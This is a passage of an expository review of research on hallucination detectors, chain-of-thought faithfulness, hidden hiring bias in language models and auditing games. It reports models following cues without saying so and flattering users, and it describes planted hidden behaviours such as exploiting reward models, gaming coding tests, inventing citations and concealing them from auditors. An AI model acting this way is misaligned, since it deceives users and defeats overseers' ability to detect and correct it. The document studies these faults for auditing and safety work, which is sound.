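If all ten answers were Lyon, the entropy would be 0. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "Lyon" would count as ten different answers, with an entropy of about 2.30.

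The entropy would also be 0 if the model answered Lyon ten times but the chemist came from Dijon. *SpanUQ* (2026) documents this blind spot in signals based on consistency, which are lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time.

Someone also has to decide how much entropy should trigger a warning. Li and colleagues compare a new question's score with the scores of questions that the model is known to answer correctly:

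p = (1 + number of those questions that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of those questions)

If 4 of 99 such questions score 1.03 or more, p is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. Warning whenever p is 0.10 or less should produce false alarms on about 10% of correctly answered questions, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Li and colleagues combine several scores in this way because they doubt that any single score can detect every kind of hallucination, and they use stricter thresholds to allow for the extra tests.

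Checking token probabilities takes less computation because it requires only one answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities, and software can highlight the improbable choices. But a token can be improbable just because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had several open models write long answers full of such details, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each detail as supported or not. The simplest probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1:

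pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that tokens in invented details score high. A whole name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token, since the only wrong part of "born in 2002" may be the last two digits. The scoring happens while the model is writing and takes hardly any extra computation. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model, which can change what the model writes.

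### How many inventions the detectors catch

Obeso and colleagues compared these methods on answers from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In each cell below, the first number is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct item, so guessing would give 0.5. The second is the share of hallucinations the method catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of correct items.

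| | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% | 0.84, 55% | 0.69, 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% | 0.79, 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% | 0.86, 69% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% | 0.88, 65% |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens. The probes did much better than either kind of entropy on long answers, though semantic entropy was designed for short answers and the researchers had to adapt it. On trivia answers from a smaller Llama model, token entropy (0.94) slightly outperformed the linear probe (0.92). The probes also did well on mathematics, which is surprising because they were trained only on invented details and trivia answers.

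The labels behind these figures contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details.

Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings if hallucinations are rare. Suppose a long answer contains 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented. A probe that catches 72% of the invented details and wrongly flags 10% of the 90 real ones will give about 7 correct warnings and 9 false ones, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), 88% of a linear probe's flags were right on one test set and only 30% on another.

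Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to make a model stop and decline to answer when a token's score was too high. The remaining answers were more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The probes also aren't designed to catch errors in which every detail is real but the connection between them is false, as when a model credits a real chemist with someone else's prize.

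When reference documents are available, another language model can compare the answer with them. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that such a detector marked at least part of 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as hallucinated (7,542 of 10,066). GPT-5.4 then examined the missed passages and attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, and the labels on the other passages are sound, the detector found about 89% of the real hallucinations. These figures don't account for false alarms, and they count a long passage as found even if the detector marked only a few words of it.

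### Where to look, but not why

A warning of this kind isn't an explanation in the strict sense, because it doesn't show why the model produced the claim. An entropy of 1.03 accurately describes how the model behaves when asked about the chemist, but it doesn't show whether the training data contained too little about her or the model confused her with somebody else. The same is true of a probe's score. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model worked nearly as well when that model read another model's text. A score computed from the reading model's activations can hardly show what went wrong in the model that wrote the text.

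Some research addresses the cause of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues cite studies that found directions in a model's activations that track whether it has information about a person or thing and influence whether it answers or declines. But they trained their own probe on labelled text, and it doesn't depend on those findings.

It is less clear whether source links count as explanations. One of Kim and colleagues' think-aloud participants regarded a citation as an explanation, since it implies that the answer came from that source. That would have been a mistake in the main experiment, where ChatGPT wrote the explanations and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. Whether the answer came from the linked source hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm a date, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. But a developer who wants the model to stop inventing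 dates needs to know more than whether a source confirms them.

### What people do with the warning

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlights based on token probabilities with 400 people. Each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw words in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%. Another saw the same sentence under all advice, reminding them to verify it. The table covers LSAT answers where the advice differed from the person's first choice:

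| | Adopted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Improbable words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 56% |

Highlighting significantly increased the rejection of wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more of the right advice, though that change could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of how well people told wrong advice from right, rose only from 0.26 to 0.36, while the criterion, their threshold for rejecting advice, fell from 0.28 to −0.13. The red words had therefore mainly made people more willing to reject advice. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. In the bean-jar task, highlighting brought no significant improvement and made people less willing to adopt good advice in full.

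The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. This is surprising because its wording was always the same, so it gave no information about which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to read more carefully. But the result comes from two LSAT questions and was only just significant (p = .04), and there was no such improvement in the bean-jar task.

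Highlights worked better in an experiment where people had something to check them against. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional companies. Participants read AI responses, some of which contained planted errors, and could open the companies' documents. GPT-5 marked the suspicious sentences. Each person completed 20 tasks with each of four displays:

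| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and short written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting were significantly better than none, but the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the documents about 9 times per 20 tasks with the written explanations, compared with 12 times with the colours alone. The evidence for that difference is weak, but several participants said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately.

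The highlights were also unusually accurate. GPT-5 had generated both the materials and the warnings, and it classified 96.5% of sentences correctly. In a final round of 20 new tasks, the researchers deliberately gave half of them wrong labels. Participants were 78.6% accurate on those and 90.0% accurate on the rest. That 78.6% is about what people had achieved without highlights, so unreliable warnings could easily remove the benefit, though the two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

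Highlights can also mark evidence instead of doubt. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts in a question that support each step of the answer. These highlights helped 63 students check answers faster.

People can't tell from a confidence rating for the whole answer which part to check. In the visual puzzles, the AI's probabilities at least showed how it rated the other options, but a chatbot that reports "85% confident" lists no alternatives. Warren and colleagues' interviewees variously took such a figure to mean the chance that the answer was correct, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer.

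Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people in the United States a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. They varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right. People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so stating high confidence also made errors slightly more believable. People's trust fell sharply when they learned that an answer was wrong, and the researchers conclude that confident errors do the most damage. They suggest designers should err towards stating too little confidence.

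Highlighting could create a similar problem without any label. *SpanUQ* warns that someone who sees a few highlighted phrases may assume that software has checked the rest. The errors a model repeats most consistently would then go unmarked and look safer than before. Researchers could test this by planting an unmarked false claim and measuring whether people accept it more often when other claims in the answer are highlighted.

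## Whether a model's stated reasoning names what drove its answer

A highlighted phrase can show a reader where a language model may be wrong, but not why. A chain of thought seems to give the reason, because it sets out steps that lead to the answer. Researchers usually can't check those steps against the true cause of the answer, because nobody knows it, but they can introduce a cause themselves and see whether the chain of thought mentions it.

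They first ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue was probably responsible, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor:

mention rate = switches to the cued option where the reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switches to the cued option

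This kind of experiment goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as suggestions from authority figures influenced models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that the rate at which models mentioned the cues was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that omitted the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

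### Why mention rates vary so much

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. The difference may be due to Young's more explicit cues, his more generous scoring, or changes to the model between the two experiments.

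The results depend heavily on how the reasoning is scored. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach the answer. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, and three other language models voted on the cases where it found none. The table leaves out a sixth cue, the order of the options, which rarely changed an answer.

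| Cue | Claude's judgement | Phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if the opinion hadn't mattered. Such reasoning passes a search for the word "professor" but fails a test of whether it relied on the opinion. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) adds that a phrase search alone gives an overall rate of 74.4%, so a mention rate means little unless the scoring method is also reported.

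Users may see a cue mentioned less often than these figures suggest. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a cue, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue, although its reasoning did 93% of the time. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, so the true gap may be smaller.

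Newer models have the same problem in less artificial tasks. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether to halt a deployment. Reframing a report reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but the models acknowledged the framing only 20 to 68% of the time. They also stressed factors that had little influence. Some of the omissions may have occurred because a change of tone is harder to name than a changed number.

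### Whether leaving out the cue makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short account of a long calculation has to leave things out. They tested this by drawing many chains of thought from the same model for the same question. If n of them end in the cued answer and c of those mention the cue, the chance of finding at least one mention in a random batch of k is

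1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor cue, this reached almost 0.9 for the small model Gemma 3 4B in batches of 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With an answer hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, larger batches hardly helped.

The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring for a job applicant or a doctor, who gets one sample, than for an auditor, who can draw 16. If each chain of thought independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, a batch of 16 would still contain at least one mention 89% of the time.

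Zaman and Srivastava argue more convincingly that a cue can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer, even if the text never mentions the cue. When they replaced such chains of thought with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of their settings, so the written steps had contributed to those answers. A reader could in principle find the weak step that let the model reach the professor's answer, but would still not learn that the professor was the reason for it.

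### Résumés that differ only in the name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used the applicant's name as the cue in a hiring test. They took 111 information technology résumés and varied only the names, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Language models then decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

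With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the gap in interview rates close to zero, but it reappeared when the researchers added realistic details. Given Meta's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed this gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

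In the settings with a significant gap, the researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, and the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Zero out of 63 is compatible with a true mention rate of up to about 5%, and a few decisions may have changed by chance. Even so, someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed the bias.

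Deleting the names doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers added a line about a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard over those from Georgetown or Emory. The colleges might also differ in prestige, so the researchers tested whether race mattered. They found the direction in the models' activations that separated Black from white candidates in a different dataset, and moved every activation to the midpoint along it. This greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to prestige.

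*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models could infer ethnicity from the languages in anonymised résumés alone, and that hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. It also found that asking for an explanation may amplify bias, whereas asking for reasoning removed it in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings. An auditor should therefore test a model with the same request for reasons that it will receive in use.

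The direction of the bias can depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions with the same work history, education and skills. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82% higher for men in every combination of model and assigned recruiter role. Part of the gap came from wording, because the men's versions used descriptions such as "technical lead" and the women's "people manager". With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. An employer who tested only interview decisions might conclude that a model favours women and miss that it suggests lower salaries for them.

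### A test that doesn't rely on the reasoning

Suppose an auditor makes two versions, A and B, of each of 1,000 résumés, puts a different name on each version, and submits them separately. The model makes the same decision about both versions in 870 pairs. It advances only A in 90 pairs and only B in 40.

If the name makes no difference, each of the 130 split decisions is like a coin toss, and we would expect about 65 on each side. The difference between heads and tails in n tosses has a standard deviation of √n, so the test statistic is

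z = (90 − 40) / √(90 + 40) = 50 / 11.4 ≈ 4.4

The gap is 5 percentage points (50 ÷ 1,000), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8 to 7.2. Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, only about once in 86,000 tests (McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no decisions). The evidence is equally strong even if none of the 2,000 rationales mentions a name.

The test shows that the model is biased but not which candidates lost out because of it. Some of the 90 decisions in A's favour may have been due to chance, so the auditor can't be sure that the name caused any particular B's rejection. Submitting each version many times would help, because a difference that persists between two versions of the same résumé is unlikely to be due to chance.

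The auditor also needs control edits, such as swapping one name for another that suggests the same group, to distinguish discrimination from the unreliability of a model that reacts to any change. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models used to retrieve résumés could be as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to edits of race or gender.

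Submitting the versions separately also avoids mistaking the effects of format and option position for discrimination. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which models had to choose between two résumés. The format and the position of the options alone produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination under the 80% rule for hiring.

### Searching for biases nobody thought to test

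A paired test normally requires someone to suspect the name in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. The software then writes two versions of many applications, with more and less of a feature, and applies McNemar's test to the decisions. It lowers the significance threshold to account for the number of features tested, so with 100 features the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.0005. The invented result above would still pass easily.

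The software discards a feature if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. The remaining biases are therefore ones that models seldom mention, not necessarily ones they never mention. The table shows the main findings for seven models:

| Task | Favoured | Models affected | Gap in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
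| Hiring | Candidates whose names or affiliations suggest they are Black | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Applicants with good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formally written applications | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| University admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

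The preference for Spanish speakers shows what such a search can add, since the job description didn't ask for any language. Some entries may be fair. For example, a lender might defend a preference for clear English.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly discarded all the open ones. A third of the natural biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, which is a little puzzling because they had passed a stricter test. The intervals may not account for the pairing.

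The definition of a mention is also broad. If a model writes that an applicant's ethnicity is irrelevant, the software counts this as citing ethnicity, even if ethnicity changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often made such statements. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan decisions it would note demographic details and call them irrelevant. An explanation that wrongly denies a bias is arguably worse than one that omits it, but this method filters out the denials.

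### What the reasoning can still add

The rationales can show how a model justified a biased decision. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debt that was too high for the income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. Neither rationale mentioned religion. Either would seem sensible alone, but comparing them shows that the model applied its debt standard inconsistently.

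Researchers disagree about how much to expect from a single rationale. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an account of how the model works. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replies that developers don't need a chain of thought to record everything that affected an answer. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for planning and memory, and asking whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor the model.

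These positions are easier to reconcile with numbers. Suppose a cue sways 10% of a model's answers. The reasoning cites the cue as a reason in 25% of those cases, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and wrongly cites it in 1% of the others. Then

P(swayed | no mention) = (0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

P(swayed | mention) = (0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.74

The probability that the cue mattered falls only from 10% to 8% when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, but rises to 74% when it does. Reasoning that omits the cue therefore can't rule out that the cue mattered, but a mention is a good reason to investigate. If the model also wrongly cited the cue in 5% of cases where it didn't matter, a mention would raise the probability to only 36%. Young's mention rates can't be used to estimate how often models wrongly cite a cue because they include only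 answers that followed the cue.

The type of task probably matters too. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful when a model has to work through steps to reach the answer. A model can easily find plausible reasons for accepting or rejecting a résumé, but it can't as easily invent the steps of a hard calculation. Outside cue experiments, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations helped other models predict their behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

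### Training models to mention what swayed them

If a model tends to leave the professor out of its stated reasoning, developers could train it not to. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this by rewarding reasoning that lets another model predict what the first would have answered without the cue. When the prediction is wrong, the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. It also discourages the model from citing a cue that made no difference.

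In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified answering no on other grounds, calling the act minor though possibly rude. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The answer was just as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now see why the model gave it.

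On a set of logic problems, training raised the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking the model for faithful or exhaustive reasoning helped much less. The improvement from training also carried over to unfamiliar cues and other sets of questions.

It did not carry over to every kind of cue. Hase and Potts measured this with a score that balances detection against false alarms:

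score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of other answers correctly left alone)

After training, the score for cues that recommended an answer rose from 34% to 72%. For cues that warned against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, it rose only from 53% to 57%. The researchers also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or swapping "most" for "least". Predictions improved by only about 2 points, and sometimes the gain came from more consistent answers instead of better reasoning. They saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. Karvonen and colleagues report broader transfer from training models to predict the effects of many different edits to real prompts.

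Hase and Potts didn't test their method on hiring, where success would be harder. A professor's opinion is a separate sentence that openly recommends an answer, so a model can learn to detect such sentences. A name on a résumé doesn't recommend anything, and it changes only a few decisions in a hundred. An employer would still need to run the paired test on such a model before relying on it to disclose discrimination.

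## Auditing language models with tools that read their internals

When a model's written reasoning gives no hint of a bias, an auditor could look for one in the model's activations instead. Researchers test whether this works with auditing games. They train a model to have a defect, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it, with or without a particular tool. The tool's value is

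gain = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams of people to audit a model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the teams detected this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Later researchers replaced the human teams with auditing agents, language models that investigate another model and report what is wrong with it. An agent can start afresh hundreds of times, so researchers can compare many tools on the same defect.

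### What the tools show an auditor

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also read or change its internals. A sparse autoencoder, for example, gives the auditor a list of labelled components that are active at each word. The labels can mislead in a specialised field. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a component labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart valve replacements in hospital records.

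An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor picks a stretch of text and asks about it in plain English, so the usefulness of the answers depends on the questions. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation at each chosen word without needing a question, but the auditor then has to work out which descriptions matter.

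Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers find a direction v that separates, say, honest answers from dishonest ones, and add it to the activation h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The auditor then compares the model's replies with and without the change. Increasing α strengthens the effect but eventually makes the text incoherent.

A simpler tool, the logit lens, converts activations from partway through the model into the words they make most likely. The Jacobian lens is a newer version that corrects for differences between the model's early and late layers.

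### Fifty-six models with a planted behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training set-ups for each behaviour. The behaviours included inventing citations when a user asked for sources on AI safety, flattering users, agreeing with users who were wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The researchers also trained the models not to admit what they were doing.

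The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times, so every success rate below is based on 896 audits.

| Available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
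| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the second-best black-box tool | 53.2% |
| Chat and the third-best black-box tool | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote a batch of varied inputs and the agent read the replies. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat (34.5 to 35.0%). The gain therefore seems to have come mostly from trying many different inputs, which requires no access to the model's internals.

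The usefulness of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They planted each behaviour either with documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it, and they used a weaker and a stronger method to stop the model admitting to it. The table shows the average effect of five white-box tools compared with chat alone:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against admitting it | Change in success rate (points) |
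|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | about 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

By these figures, the white-box tools made almost no difference on average across all 56 models. Honesty steering lowered that average considerably, and without it the other four tools together would have gained roughly 3 points. Activation oracles and another form of steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

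Some tools helped much more on particular models than they did on average. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user brought up specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but with one black-box tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

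The scoring was generous because the agent had ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none. A hospital or bank would need to know that rate before acting on an agent's report.

### Useful output that the agent did not use

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In the audit of the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue by listing components for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Reports on another model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which the agent mistook for ordinary flattery.

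Agents also ignored some tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered one of the black-box tools, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

Clinicians had similar trouble with heatmaps from biased chest X-ray models. The heatmaps showed the evidence but not what it meant. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow. But Karvonen and colleagues gave similar tools to much stronger models and saw no improvement, which gives some reason for doubt.

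### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues used a system called CHIVE to study the natural behaviour of language models. In CHIVE, one model reads another's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and flags anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns something from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit, giving the range as 2 to 9, for example. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had been causing it.

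In another case, a model hallucinated a file name because its instructions told it to write nothing except the required output. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Editing the instructions thus revealed a cause that a hallucination probe could not have identified.

The researchers used these experiments to test three tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the parameters, and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in its place. The scores below, for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma, are the probability of ranking an edit that mattered above one that didn't, so guessing would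 give 0.5:

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini perform considerably worse. Using more tool calls, better prompts or a different target model made no difference.

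The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered (0.6%). Weaker hints of a link were common, but mostly repeated what Opus could already see in the conversation.

The natural language autoencoder's output made Opus less likely to conclude that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did. Opus's accuracy on edits that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on edits that didn't matter rose from 74% to 81%. In signal-detection terms, sensitivity went from 1.26 to 1.21 and the criterion rose from 0.02 to 0.27.

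In one case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

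The researchers acknowledge that the test is somewhat artificial, because an auditor who wants to know whether an edit matters can simply try it. Defenders also argue that these tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result still weakens the claim that the tool found something nobody would have thought of.

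### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Training worked better than reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations with a proposed edit, asked whether the edit would change their behaviour, and trained them on the measured answers. They then tested whether the models could judge if a user's stated opinion had swayed their verdict on a moral dilemma, a task that wasn't part of the training.

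Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B always reported that the opinion had swayed it. After training, it reported this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had swayed it and 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less, going from never reporting that it had been swayed to reporting it in 11% of the cases where it had been, with no false alarms. On new conversations from ordinary use, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

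The models had probably not learned to look inside themselves. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen trained on the data about Llama did as well as Llama. Training models to write full explanations was less successful than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the effects the explanations confidently described were often wrong.

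### Medical models with a bias about gender, age or race

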